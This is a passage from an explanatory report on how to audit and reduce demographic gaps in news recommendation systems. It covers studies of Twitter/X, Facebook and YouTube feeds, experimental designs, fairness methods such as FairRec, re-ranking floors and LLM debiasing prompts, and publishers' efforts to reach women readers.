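| What readers say they want | 60% | 50% | 10 points | 11.3 points |
| Most recent clicks | 74.9% | 50% | 24.9 points | None |

A company is most likely to have the data in the last row. An auditor looking at the site after round five would find that politics makes up 74.9% of group A's clicks and 71.3% of its feed. Based on those figures, the site would seem to show these readers slightly too little politics. A company that wanted as many clicks as possible could show group A only politics.

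Clicks under equal exposure are the best of these benchmarks for explaining a gap, because they remove the effect of what the site chose to show. But this measure treats an impulsive click the same as a considered one. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* distinguishes what people actually want when choosing from what they would ideally want. People were more likely to choose recommendations based on their actual wants, and enjoyed them more. Recommendations based on their ideals left them feeling that their time was better spent, and made them more willing to pay for the service and use it again. An auditor should therefore report clicks and stated wants separately, and treat a large difference between them as a finding.

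### Stated interests, recommendations and clicks in one app

*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) compares the interests people selected in a mobile news app, the stories recommended to them and the stories they opened. The logs cover January to June 2026 and include 1,583 user profiles and 17,512 clicks.

For 77% of the 698 people with both a profile and usable clicks, the category they clicked most was one of their selected interests. When Park shuffled the selected interests among the users, the figure was still 62%. Selected interests therefore help predict what a person will read, but much less than the 77% figure alone suggests.

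The recommended lists explained even less. Park could compare each of 11,440 clicks with the list the app generated for the reader that day, and only 11.3% of the clicked stories were on it. Lists of the same length drawn at random from all the articles the app recommended that day would have contained 9.1%, a difference of 2.2 points (95% interval 0.6 to 4.4). Most clicks came from elsewhere in the app, including 65% from headline sections and 14% from category pages.

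The largest category made up 37% of all recommendations but 69% of all clicks. This gap can overstate how much readers narrowed the selection themselves, because most people had far more recommendations than clicks, and someone who opens three stories can't cover more than three categories. Park corrected for this by drawing from each person's recommendations only as many stories as the person had opened. Among people with at least ten clicks, the difference then almost disappeared on one measure of variety. Among the 251 people with the fullest records, the largest category's share was still about 7 points higher in their clicks than in the matched recommendations.

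These results rule out the personalised list as the sole cause of what the app's users read. Other parts of the system could still affect it, because the app's owners also decide what goes into the headline sections and how prominent those are. The app may also have influenced which interests people selected. Park had only the current version of each profile, and people could have changed theirs after months of using the app. The logs also don't record the order of events within a day, so some people may have opened a story before it reached their list.

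Park didn't compare demographic groups, but the same three measurements would help locate a demographic gap. Suppose equal proportions of an app's female and male users choose politics as an interest, but politics makes up 18% of women's lists and 26% of men's. That gap would have appeared before anyone could click on that day's list. If the lists matched and only the clicks differed, the auditor would next examine the headline sections and how readers chose among the stories.

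### Clicks compared with stated wants

Many audits compare a ranked feed with the latest posts from the accounts a person follows. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* reports that Twitter's ranking amplified far-left accounts by 21.8% (95% interval 5.0% to 42.6%) for far-left participants who already followed them, so the choice of whom to follow can't explain the difference. But Milli and colleagues point out that this comparison doesn't separate the algorithm's effect from people's preferences. People may want the posts the algorithm picks from the accounts they follow and have no way to ask for them.

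In February 2023, researchers tested whether Twitter's ranked feed matched what users wanted to see. They recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed and the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They showed each person both sets in random order and asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it. The users did not prefer the political tweets that the algorithm had selected. The ranked feed also contained more anger and more hostility towards the other political side than the latest tweets did.

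This rules out the claim that Twitter's ranking gave people more of the political tweets they said they wanted. But stated preferences are still an imperfect guide. When the researchers built a feed from the tweets each person valued most, those tweets expressed less anger, but more of them may have agreed with the person's views. Feeds built this way could therefore widen some differences between groups.

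A later study, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), compared X's feed with people's broader values. The researchers surveyed 715 American users in September and October 2024 about 19 values, such as tradition, caring and concern for nature. They used a language model to judge which values each post expressed, then calculated how closely the ranking of values in the posts matched the ranking in each person's answers. A score of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

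| Compared with the user's own values | All users | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts from followed accounts | 0.302 | About the same | About the same |
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| Posts the user liked | – | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts the user reposted | – | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts the user replied to | – | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly followed accounts, and liked and reposted posts, that shared their values, but the ranking favoured other values, especially for Democrats. In a replication, the score for amplified posts was still negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037). The feed therefore did not merely reproduce the values of the accounts people had chosen to follow.

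Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are the reason. People reply to posts that annoy them, X weights replies heavily, and the algorithm then finds more posts of that kind. The evidence for this step is thin. Only 6.8% of the 961 likes, reposts and replies collected from 149 people were replies, or about 65, and the researchers note that nobody has tested the loop causally. X may also have changed since then. Its former head of product, Nikita Bier, said that the platform had adjusted its algorithm and cut recommendations of such posts by an order of magnitude, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容，以提高用户互动率* (2026).

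The study compared political parties and values, not genders or topics. It is relevant to demographic gaps because one rule can suit two groups unequally if they use the reply button differently. Michael Bernstein, the paper's senior author, told Stanford HAI (2026), in *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You*, that people sometimes engage with posts out of agreement and sometimes out of anger, and that platforms wrongly treat all engagement as a wish to see more.

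An auditor can also let people build the comparison feed. In experiments with 141 and 250 participants, reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), people chose how much weight each value had in ranking their feed. The resulting feeds differed substantially from engagement-ranked feeds. If women's and men's self-built feeds were much more alike than their ordinary ones, taste would be a poor explanation for the difference between their ordinary feeds.

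### Own-group bias in Facebook's feed

Agan and colleagues studied one reason why what people click on might differ from what they want in ways related to race. People rely more on stereotypes and gut reactions when they choose quickly, so a model trained on quick choices may learn a bias that its users don't hold on reflection.

The researchers began with an experiment in which 981 people chose films recommended by strangers. They randomly assigned the strangers names that suggested a race and gender. People with 15 minutes and a calm clock were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender's name suggested their own group. For people with five minutes and a clock counting down in milliseconds, the difference was 3.1 points. The researchers trained one model on each set of choices. The model trained on hurried choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher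 on average, while the model trained on unhurried choices ranked them about one place higher.

A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no clear own-group bias in their choices. But models trained on those choices ranked own-group recommendations 3.3 places higher when trained on hurried choices and 1.9 places higher when trained on unhurried ones. A ranker can therefore show a clear group difference even when a direct check of its training data finds none.

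The researchers then studied real Facebook feeds in video calls with 662 American users. Interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in each feed, and users rated every post by a person on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 ("definitely want to see"). Among posts that a user wanted equally, those from people of the user's own race appeared 1.19 places higher, with a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 1.6. In India, the team compared Hindu and Muslim users' feeds in a sample of 200 and found a difference of 1.11 places.

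For 104 of the American users, the team recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. People of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts the user wanted most, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed, and 59.9% of the ten the user had responded to. Judged by the users' ratings, Facebook showed too many own-race posts, but an auditor who measured preference by responses would have concluded that it showed too few.

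In the study, users' considered preferences, as measured by their ratings, don't fully explain the order of posts. Social pressure to give polite ratings is an unlikely cause of the difference, because users didn't know that the study was about race, and none of the 50 asked guessed it. Closeness is harder to rule out. The difference remained when the researchers left out family members, but people may also talk more often with friends of their own race.

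The evidence that quick choices cause the bias is weaker. Facebook's friend suggestions, which people say they consider more carefully, showed no detectable own-race bias, and the interval excluded a difference of more than 0.19 places. But friend suggestions come from a different algorithm, and the team asked users how familiar each suggested person was, not how much they wanted to see that person. The posts also came from friends and weren't necessarily news, so the effect may differ in size for news stories.

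### Randomised trials and feed swaps

Researchers can also test a recommender on real people by deciding at random who gets which feed, or by giving the same people both.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Lower Quantity, Higher Quality*, used a browser extension to switch 243 users of X between feeds in late 2023. After a week of ordinary use, each person spent one week seeing only the ranked feed and one week seeing only the chronological feed, in either order. The researchers recorded more than 800,000 tweets. The ranked feed contained less news than the chronological one, and its news came from outlets that were less extreme, less likely to share the user's politics and slightly more reliable. The researchers had expected the ranked feed to favour like-minded and extreme sources.

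Each person received both feeds, so differences between people can't explain the result. It shows that X's ranking did more than pass on the news that followed accounts had posted. The result doesn't show which mix people wanted, and their opinions of the platform hardly changed between weeks.

An auditor could use the same method to find how much ranking contributes to a demographic gap:

ranking's contribution = gap in the ranked feed − gap in the chronological feed

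Suppose news makes up 12% of men's ranked feeds and 8% of women's. In their chronological feeds, the shares are 15% and 13%. The gap is 4 points with ranking and 2 without, so ranking adds 2 points. The other 2 come from whom people follow and how often those accounts post. The platform's earlier suggestions may have influenced whom people follow. Wang and colleagues describe how Twitter kept a random 1% of users on a chronological feed as a control group. A company with such a group and demographic labels could do this calculation without a new experiment.

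Holzleitner and colleagues tested personalisation on Aftenposten's front page for 34 days from 30 November 2023. They randomly gave about 58,000 subscribers either the ordinary ranking or the version in which personal relevance made up a fifth of the score. Subscribers with the personalised page opened a larger share of the stories they saw, scrolled less and spent longer reading. They also saw and read a more varied selection, less concentrated on the most popular articles.

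The trial is good evidence for the preference side. Subscribers didn't choose their version, so keener readers can't explain the higher click-through rate. The longer reading times suggest that the extra clicks weren't all on misleading headlines. The trial also shows that personalisation doesn't have to narrow what people read. But the researchers analysed only established subscribers using phones, who had long histories for the model to learn from, so the results may not hold for new or occasional readers.

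The trial's measures didn't separate subscribers by gender or age, and variety can increase for everyone while the gap between groups widens. For example, the ordinary page might give everyone 70% politics, 15% sport and 15% culture, while a personalised version gives men 50% politics, 40% sport and 10% culture, and gives women 50% politics, 10% sport and 40% culture. Both groups then have a more even mix, but the gap in sport has grown from zero to 30 percentage points.

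Trials that count clicks in only one part of a site can also mislead. Holzleitner and colleagues describe an experiment on 10,000 Google News users, published in 2010, in which a better recommender raised click-through rates on recommended stories by 30%. The overall homepage rate didn't rise, so the recommendations apparently took clicks from other sections. Users did visit the site 14% more often, which suggests they found some benefit. Similarly, if a group clicks more on its recommendations after a change, its members may only be finding the same stories in a different place.

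### What the YouTube simulation can prove

Tan and colleagues added a simulation to their experiment with male-coded and female-coded YouTube accounts, which had received different political news. They wanted to know whether such differences could develop without any initial difference in political interests. Each simulated account starts with a random mix of 21 political issues and a gender label. The program then scores how similar any two accounts i and j are:

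similarity = match between their issue mixes + β × (1 if they have the same label, otherwise 0)

The number β is a bonus for sharing a gender label. The more similar account j is, the more likely the program is to recommend j's issues to i, with a chance proportional to

e^(similarity ÷ τ)

where τ controls how much randomness remains. After each recommendation, issues that are already prominent in both accounts' mixes gain weight, and the program repeats the process for 150 steps.

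Even a small bonus can have a large effect when τ is low. Suppose two accounts match i's mix equally well but only one has i's label. With β = 0.05 and τ = 0.05, the program is e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as likely to choose that account as the other. With τ = 0.5, it is only 1.1 times as likely. In the simulations, a higher β made the two groups' issues less alike up to a point, and a higher τ kept them more alike.

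The simulation therefore shows that a recommender can give groups different political news even if they start with the same political tastes. As Tan and colleagues say, it doesn't show that YouTube works this way. The program separates the genders because Tan and colleagues built in a mechanism for doing so. If β were zero, the labels would have no effect, and any difference between the groups would be due to chance.

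The bonus might represent real factors such as shared hobbies that act as a proxy for gender, but someone who attributes the differences to reader preference would count those hobbies as a legitimate signal. The equations also treat both labels and all 21 issues alike, so they can't explain why the male-coded accounts got more crime news.

In the earlier example, a small difference in click-through rates between groups A and B produced a growing gap without any bonus. Two different mechanisms can thus lead to similar results, so reproducing a gap doesn't identify its cause. To choose between them, a researcher would need to know whether YouTube's predictions for an account change when its viewing history stays the same and only the gender of similar viewers changes. YouTube could test that inside its own system.

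### An experiment that would settle a given case

Suppose public-affairs stories make up 14% of what a news app shows women and 20% of what it shows men. The publisher can find out why with a two-stage experiment.

For the first month, the publisher randomly selects half the women and half the men to receive the same mix of topics. It chooses the stories within each topic at random and varies their positions. Everyone else keeps the ordinary feed. The publisher compares click-through rates by topic in the equal-mix feeds. It also shows these readers a list of thirty headlines and asks them to take their time picking the ten stories they would most like to receive. The limit is important because readers could otherwise say they want more of everything.

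For the next three months, the publisher trains a new model only on clicks from the equal-mix feeds and randomly divides those readers again. Half get a version that never updates, and half get one that keeps learning from its own readers' clicks. The difference between these versions measures the effect of the feedback loop. The publisher keeps clicks from the other feeds out of both models because those clicks partly reflect what the old system showed readers.

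| Result | Best explanation |
| --- | --- |
| Women and men click and choose alike in the equal-mix stage | The old system produced the gap |
| Women click and choose less public affairs, and both new versions soon have a gap of about 6 points | Preference |
| The fixed version has a 2-point gap, while the learning version's gap grows towards 6 | A small difference in clicks that the loop enlarges |
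| Women choose as much public affairs as men but click on less | Something between wanting the news and opening it, such as lack of time or off-putting coverage |

Before it starts, the publisher should write down these readings and the smallest gap it cares about. If the public-affairs share of individual readers' feeds has a standard deviation of 10 points, the publisher needs about 784 readers of each gender in each of two versions, or roughly 3,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference in the gender gap between the versions. A newspaper with Aftenposten's number of subscribers could easily manage that.

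The experiment separates the effect of the current recommender from the effect of readers' existing interests, but it can't show where those interests came from. A woman who has seen political coverage aimed at men for twenty years may still skip political news during a month of fair recommendations, and the publisher would record that as her preference.

Outside researchers can't retrain a platform's model, but they could recruit equal numbers of women and men, swap their feeds as Wang and colleagues did, and ask them about individual posts as Milli and colleagues did. That would show how much ranking adds to a gap and whether either group wants the difference. To measure the feedback loop, they would still need the platform to reset some users' histories.

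## Reducing a difference and measuring the cost

A remedy can remove a gap under one standard of fairness but not under another, so the choice of remedy depends on the standard the auditor started with.

| Standard | Remedy that serves it | What it can leave unsolved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Demographic parity | Re-rank every group's lists to the same mix | People lose stories they would have opened |
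| Low attribute predictability | Train the model to hide the attribute | One group may still get worse recommendations |
| Equal usefulness | Add or reweight data on the badly served group | Groups may still see different topics |
| Calibration | Re-rank towards each reader's past clicks | Gaps that the old system created |
| A minimum of public affairs | Re-rank with a floor | Gaps above the floor |

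*The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation* (2026) groups remedies by whether they change the training data, the training itself or the finished ranking. Changes to the data include adjusting the proportions of user groups and adding invented users. Re-ranking needs no retraining, so a publisher can use it with a model it bought.

### Training a model to hide gender

FairRec, from 2020, was the first fairness method designed for news. It builds on NRMS, which gives each reader a list of numbers based on past clicks. An obvious way to hide gender would be to train a second program to guess it from that list, and adjust the list until the guesses fail. But gender helps to predict clicks, so training the model to predict clicks keeps putting the information back. *FairRec* gives it somewhere else to go:

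1. The model makes two lists of numbers for each reader, u₁ and u₂, from the same clicks.
2. One program guesses gender from u₁, and training changes u₁ to make the guesses more accurate.
3. Another program guesses gender from u₂, and training changes u₂ to make the guesses less accurate.
4. A penalty keeps the two lists orthogonal, or at right angles, so that u₂ doesn't repeat what is in u₁.
5. During training, the sum u₁ + u₂ predicts clicks. When the site ranks stories for readers, it uses only u₂.

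The combined loss, which training tries to make as small as possible, is

L = L_R + λ_G L_G + λ_D L_D − λ_A L_A

L_R is the error in predicting clicks, and L_G is the error in guessing gender from u₁. L_D measures the overlap between the two lists and is zero when they are orthogonal. L_A is the error in guessing gender from u₂. It has a minus sign because the recommender is trained to increase this error, while the program making the guess is trained to reduce it. The three λ weights were all 0.5.

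Here is an example with lists of two numbers, though real lists are longer. Suppose a male reader has u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1), a football story is (2, 1) and a fashion story is (−1, 0.9). To score a story, we multiply its numbers by the reader's matching numbers and add the results. Training uses u₁ + u₂ = (1, 1), so the football story scores 2 + 1 = 3 and the fashion story scores −1 + 0.9 = −0.1. With u₂ alone they score 1 and 0.9, so the gap between them shrinks from 3.1 to 0.1.

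The researchers tested FairRec on a month of clicks by 10,000 users, of whom 4,228 had given their gender. For the other users, they turned off the parts of the training that relied on gender. The table shows the attribute predictability of each method's lists, measured with a separate program on equal numbers of men and women. It also shows the AUC, which is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a story the reader clicked than to one the reader skipped.

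| Method | Gender guessed from top story | Gender guessed from top ten | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NRMS | 63.1% | 70.1% | 62.9% |
| Penalty for unequal predicted clicks | 60.8% | 67.2% | – |
| Hiding gender in a single list | 58.9% | 66.7% | – |
| FairRec | 51.1% | 53.4% | 62.0% |
| Random order | 50.1% | 50.0% | – |

FairRec removed most of the gender signal, and its AUC was 0.9 points lower than that of NRMS, a loss of about 7% of NRMS's advantage over chance. The program that guessed gender was tested on roughly 350 people, and a single group of that size has a margin of error of about 5 points. FairRec's improvement over NRMS in hiding gender is clearly larger than that margin, but its difference from random order is not.

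The two kinds of score come from different tasks. The models ranked the whole pool of stories for the gender test, but only stories that readers had been shown for the AUC. The AUC is also an average over all users, so it can't show whether the loss was larger for women or for men.

### FairRank and later methods

FairRec computes a summary of the reader before it processes the story it scores. Many rankers instead compare each candidate story with the reader's history in detail, which tends to reveal more about gender. Any skew in which stories become candidates adds to the problem.

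*FairRank* adapts the idea to these rankers. It sums up the reader once alongside a story the site displayed and once alongside a random story from the whole pool, and hides gender in both summaries. An extra penalty applies when the two summaries lead to different guesses about gender. On the FairRec data, with four different rankers, a program guessed gender from the top ten stories with these results:

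- **Original rankers:** 56.7% to 59.0% correct
- **With FairRec's method:** 55.0% to 56.2%
- **With FairRank:** 52.4% to 53.7%

FairRank lowered the AUC by 0.4 to 0.5 points. The results were similar on a second dataset with 50,000 labelled users.

These percentages can't be compared with FairRec's original ones. NRMS scored 70.1% in the first paper and 56.7% in the second, on the same users, largely because the second test ranked 100 random stories instead of the whole pool. An auditor who sets a target for attribute predictability therefore also has to specify the pool of stories to be ranked.

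Both methods are now mainly of historical interest, and newer work addresses some of their practical problems. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (2026) describes a single model whose level of fairness the operator can adjust after training. *Improving Recommendation Fairness via Graph Structure and Representation Augmentation* (2025) removes the links between users and items that carry the most information about gender and tries to keep the rest. For sites with no gender labels, *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs* (2025) uses language models to infer the labels and allows for errors in them during training. All three are general methods, and news is harder than films or music because most stories are new each day.

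### Does hiding gender remove real interests?

The objection that hiding gender removes stories people like is strongest for interests that differ between men and women. Suppose 60% of men and 20% of women are football fans, and each fan's list makes this obvious. A program that guesses "man" for every fan and "woman" for everyone else is right about 60% of men and 80% of women, or 70% overall. For its accuracy to fall to FairRec's 53.4%, the share of men with an obvious football list could be only about 7 points higher than the share of women. Many male fans would have to lose football stories, or many women who aren't fans would have to get them.

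Defenders reply that individual interests remain in u₂, and the FairRec paper gives an example. A woman had clicked a story about a former baseball player with brain cancer. NRMS gave two American football stories scores of 0.24 and 0.20, while FairRec gave them 0.81 and 0.75. The paper takes this as a sign that FairRec found an interest that NRMS had missed because of her gender. The higher scores could equally be a mistake, since someone who reads about a cancer patient may not be interested in American football.

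The reply is right about interests that have little to do with gender, and the small loss of accuracy suggests that much of what people click reflects such interests. But the researchers concede in a footnote that interests unrelated to gender may end up in both lists, and the site discards u₁ when it ranks articles.

Asking readers to rate recommendations is a better test than looking at a few examples. In *The Effect of Gender De-biased Recommendations*, Krause, Göritz and Gratz (2025) showed people in Germany either ordinary recommendations for adult education courses or ones with the influence of gender removed. In the 762 responses they analysed, women rated the adjusted lists lower, both for quality and for how much they liked the courses, while men had no clear preference. A short explanation of gender bias made no significant difference.

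The ordinary and adjusted models scored the same on offline accuracy, so those scores could not have predicted this. Women made up 74% of the people in the training data, so the ordinary model may have suited them better, which could explain their ratings. If so, men might be the ones to object on a news site with mostly male readers. The study is a reason to ask readers of each gender about a change, but it is weak evidence of how they would answer for news, because it used a different method from FairRec and measured opinions about courses.

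Zhang, Goh and colleagues, in *The Effect of Gender-Aware Curation Algorithms on User Engagement*, studied the opposite change. In late 2023, a short-video platform in Asia randomly assigned about 400,000 users to a comment ranking that used their gender or one that didn't. Using gender raised the time people spent browsing comments by 1.0%, with no difference between men and women. Women became 2.6% more likely to post a comment and men 3.5% less likely.

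Women had been 25% less likely than men to comment. If men's rate was 100 and women's 75, the new rates would be 96.5 and about 77, which narrows the gap to 20%. Most of the narrowing came from men commenting less, which is a poor way to achieve equality. Hiding an attribute can reduce engagement somewhat and still leave a gap in participation.

Hiding gender makes the most sense when the harm is that a system treats people as typical of their group. It does not guarantee a minimum of public-affairs news.

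### Re-ranking with a floor or a quota

A floor is simple to apply. The software takes the reader's highest-scoring public-affairs stories until it has the minimum number, fills the remaining places with the highest-scoring stories left, and sorts the whole list by score. A quota instead fixes the exact number of stories for each topic.

The cost in predicted clicks can be worked out before launch. Take the example site again, where group A's lists have four sport stories and two on public affairs, and group B's have the reverse. Suppose the model predicts these chances of a click for a typical reader in each group, with the next-best story in brackets:

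| | Sport | Public affairs | Everything else |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reader in A | 12%, 11%, 10%, 9% (5%) | 8%, 7% (4%) | 10%, 9%, 7%, 6% (5%) |
| Reader in B | 9%, 7% (4%) | 12%, 11%, 10%, 8% (5%) | 10%, 9%, 7%, 6% (5%) |

Both lists add up to 0.89 predicted clicks per visit. Requiring at least three public-affairs stories replaces A's weakest story, which has a 6% predicted chance of a click, with one at 4%, and leaves B's list unchanged. A quota of three sport and three public-affairs stories replaces a 9% story with a 4% one in A's list, and an 8% story with a 4% one in B's.

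| Rule | Predicted clicks, A | Predicted clicks, B | Clicks lost per 1,000 visits by each | Public-affairs gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | 0.89 | 0.89 | – | 20 points |
| Floor of three | 0.87 | 0.89 | 20 | 10 points |
| Quota of three and three | 0.84 | 0.85 | 90 | 0 points |

The quota reduces clicks by more than four times as much as the floor does, so it makes sense only if the gap itself is the harm.

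These estimates depend on how accurate the predictions are. If the old feed rarely showed A's readers any politics, the model's 4% is based on little evidence, and the true cost could be lower or higher. A feed can also meet a floor by putting all three stories at the bottom, where few people look. FA*IR, a re-ranking method from outside news, prevents this by setting a minimum at each point in the list, such as one story in the top three, two in the top six and three in the top ten.

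*D-RDW* (2025) applies a more general form of re-ranking to news. Editors set a target mix of article features, and the software fills the list to match. The target is meant to serve the deliberative view of democracy, but editors can change it. The researchers report that D-RDW had the best overall result when they combined scores for diversity, accuracy and energy use. A publisher that gave more weight to accuracy might rank the methods differently.

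Re-ranking suits the way newsrooms already work. Holzleitner and colleagues describe rules that remove old or overly niche stories after the software has ranked them. In the interview study *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), engineers at news organisations described diversity as a business rule as well as a goal. One linked a lack of diversity to news fatigue, saying that too many articles about wars led to fewer visits.

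However, different rules can conflict. Higley and colleagues found that remedies for bias, fairness and diversity often act at the same re-ranking step and can't easily be combined. On the example site, calibration would put two public-affairs stories in A's list, but the floor requires three. The publisher has to decide which rule takes priority and should run its checks on the final list.

### A trial with 120 newsletter readers

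Higley and colleagues launched POPROX, their newsletter of Associated Press (AP) stories, in January 2025 with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Subscribers can rate their interest in 14 topics. NRMS cannot use these ratings as input, so the builders give it the definition of each topic as though it were a headline.

Sun, Zent and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Domestic and Global Perspectives*, used the platform to test re-ranking on real readers for five weeks in May and June 2025. They randomly divided 120 Americans into three groups of 40. The first group got ten stories a day, calibrated to the topics they had clicked before. For the second group, the software also matched the balance of domestic and world news to AP's output that day. It added one story at a time, choosing the one with the highest value of

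0.15 × predicted interest − 0.25 × topic mismatch − 0.60 × location mismatch

The third group got the same selection, but a language model, GPT-4o mini, rewrote some headlines to connect them to the reader's interests.

The location target was the same for everyone, so this part of the method is closer to demographic parity than to calibration. The table shows the location mismatch in what people were shown and what they clicked, with the first group set to 100.

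| Group | Mismatch in stories shown | Mismatch in stories clicked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Topic only | 100 | 100 |
| Topic and location | 3 | 7 |
| Topic and location, rewritten headlines | 8 | 8 |

The first group's mismatch in stories shown started at about 0.06. If AP's stories were half world news and half domestic, a list with one third of one kind and two thirds of the other would have about that score. Reducing the score by 97% would raise the one-third share to about 47%.

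People's reading therefore followed the lists closely. This doesn't show that their tastes changed, because someone who clicks at random from a more balanced list will also read a more balanced selection.

The trial found no significant loss of clicks, but the analysis covered only the 67 people who clicked at least once, so it could have missed a moderate loss. Readers in the first group had about a 4% chance of opening a given story, after adjustment for its position and their interests. Past interest in a topic had a stronger effect on clicks in both groups with location matching.

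Rewriting headlines didn't make people's reading more balanced overall. Headlines that linked a story to a specific event the person had read about did seem to help, raising the odds of a click by about 42%, but only a tenth of the stories in that group got one. The researchers had required a closer match after an early pilot, in which one rewrite compared a story about Virginia Giuffre's death to leadership changes at 7-Eleven as two stories of "determination".

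The evidence on satisfaction comes from only 94 surveys of 28 people. Agreement that a newsletter should have a variety of domestic and international news fell by about 14% in the first group and stayed the same in the others. Sun and colleagues suggest that balanced lists may teach readers to value balance. But each group had only nine or ten respondents, so one person changing their mind could account for most of the difference between groups. The trial didn't compare men with women or young readers with old ones, so its effect on demographic gaps is unknown.

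### Telling a language model to avoid bias

For a chatbot, the easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. Rotar and colleagues tried three versions in their test of pronouns and social roles. In the first, they told the model that it was an unbiased recommender. In the second, they asked it to reflect on possible biases and be fair to every group, and in the third, they named the attribute, such as gender. The table shows the gender gap for news, measured as before by how much the similarity to the neutral list varied between "him", "her" and "them".

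| Model | No instruction | Unbiased role | General instruction | Instruction naming gender |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 2 | 0.223 | 0.265 | 0.134 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.138 | 0.125 | 0.068 | 0.091 |
| Mistral | 0.035 | 0.082 | 0.035 | 0.083 |

The general instruction narrowed the gap for Gemma and Llama but made no difference for Mistral, and the other two instructions more than doubled Mistral's gap. When the researchers compared the meaning of the titles instead of the exact words, the general instruction's benefit shrank to 15% for Gemma and 28% for Llama.

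Llama's improvement also came with a drop in how well its news suited readers. With the general instruction, its score on this measure fell from 0.61 to about 0.46, even when the prompt didn't mention gender. The other two models' scores hardly changed. The age gaps for news were no more informative than in the test without instructions. The study's main reported improvement, 74%, was for job recommendations.

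Naming gender in the prompt could also backfire. When the prompt contained "her" and told the models not to be biased about gender, they recommended more stories about women's sport and women's achievements. Lists for "him" and "them" stayed largely the same. With this instruction, a woman who had clicked on tax policy would get different news from a man with the same history. These were small models from 2023 and 2024, so anyone using a newer one would need to test the wording again.

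### What publishers have tried

Most publishers that have worked on demographic gaps wanted more female readers. Press Gazette found in 2023 that men's share of visits to leading news sites was on average 20.2 percentage points higher than women's. On Fox News's site, 69.5% of visitors were men.

The Financial Times (FT) has the best-documented programme. Nieman Lab's *If the Financial Times were a person, it would be a man* (2018), titled after a remark in the FT's focus groups, describes a dashboard that shows the newsroom in real time what female subscribers are reading. *The Financial Times*, an account by Hennessy, the FT's digital editor for audience engagement, describes Project XX. Since 2017, editors have picked one story a day that they expect to do well with women, promoted it high on the home page, in a popular news email and on social media, and tracked how it performs (Hennessy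 lists these steps in a separate description of the project).

The FT chooses the stories by comparing women's share of a story's page views with their share for an average story. Women made up only about 25% of subscribers, so even the stories that did best by this measure had more male than female readers. Some of these stories were on obscure parts of financial regulation, and a recommender that relied on stereotypes would probably have missed them. Women also told the paper that they didn't want a section labelled as for women.

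Project XX changes the page for everyone, so the site doesn't have to guess each visitor's gender, and men see the story too. Hennessy reports that a trial showed clear benefits for engagement but gives no figures. Several other changes were also under way during the trial.

The FT's consulting arm now sells a tool that measures how often women appear in a publisher's text and pictures. Ponsford (2023), in *FT offers lessons for news publishers on how to reach more women*, quotes its head of product saying that more women in the content tends to bring more women readers. The claim comes from the seller, and the link may not be causal. Stories about childcare, for example, may both feature and attract more women because of their subject. A publisher could test the claim by showing readers the same story with randomly assigned photographs.

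When women made up under 30% of The Economist's subscribers, the gender split of its audience still varied by subject. According to Digiday's *The Economist’s subscriber base is 70 percent male*, one of its content hubs drew an audience that was 64% female, while its hub on Brexit had the reverse split.

Publishers have written much less about closing age gaps than gender gaps. The German broadcaster DW has noticed that the two can overlap, because women make up a larger share of its users under 35. DW's *Why women still consume less news* also describes barriers that changing the ranking cannot remove, such as the cost of mobile data in Kenya and Ghana, and recommends formats that use less data or work offline.

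### Checks after a change

The safest way to introduce a remedy is to give it to a random half of each demographic group for a month while the other half keeps the old version. Comparing this month with last month instead would mix the effect of the remedy with the effect of the news, since an election raises interest in politics however stories are ranked. The comparison should include everyone assigned to each version, even people who stop visiting. Otherwise, a change that drives readers away could look like a success among those who stay.

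The first check is how many public-affairs stories each group is shown on average, and what share of its members are shown fewer than the minimum. If the remedy was meant to hide gender, the auditor should also train a new program to predict gender from the new lists, because the model was trained to defeat the original program. It also helps to test for age and race, which may still be predictable from the lists.

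The second is response, for which the click-through rate can be misleading because a floor adds stories that the model predicted people would skip. In the example above, group A's readers were expected to open 0.15 public-affairs stories per visit when shown two, a rate of 7.5%, and 0.19 when shown three, a rate of 6.3%. They would read more public affairs even though the rate fell, so the auditor should report clicks per visit alongside the rate. For films, Kheya (2025) similarly presents the share of action and romance in men's and women's lists next to the accuracy of those lists.

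Measuring satisfaction takes a large survey. If about 60% of readers are satisfied, detecting a fall of 5 percentage points with 80% probability requires around 1,500 answers from each group on each version.

The last check covers people the remedy wasn't aimed at. In this invented result, a site introduced a floor of three public-affairs stories to help readers under 30:

| Group | Public-affairs stories per visit | Clicks per visit | Satisfied |
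| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 30 | 1.9 → 3.2 | 0.80 → 0.79 | 62% → 61% |
| 65 and over | 4.5 → 4.5 | 0.95 → 0.95 | 70% → 70% |
| Rural readers, all ages | 2.0 → 3.2 | 0.85 → 0.77 | 67% → 59% |

The floor worked as intended for young readers. But in rural readers' lists, it mostly displaced stories about farming and local roads, which they valued. If rural readers are 5% of the audience, their loss lowers the site's average by only 0.004 clicks a visit, too little for anyone to notice in the total. The site could fix this by counting local decisions about roads as public affairs, or by reserving a place for one local story in each list.

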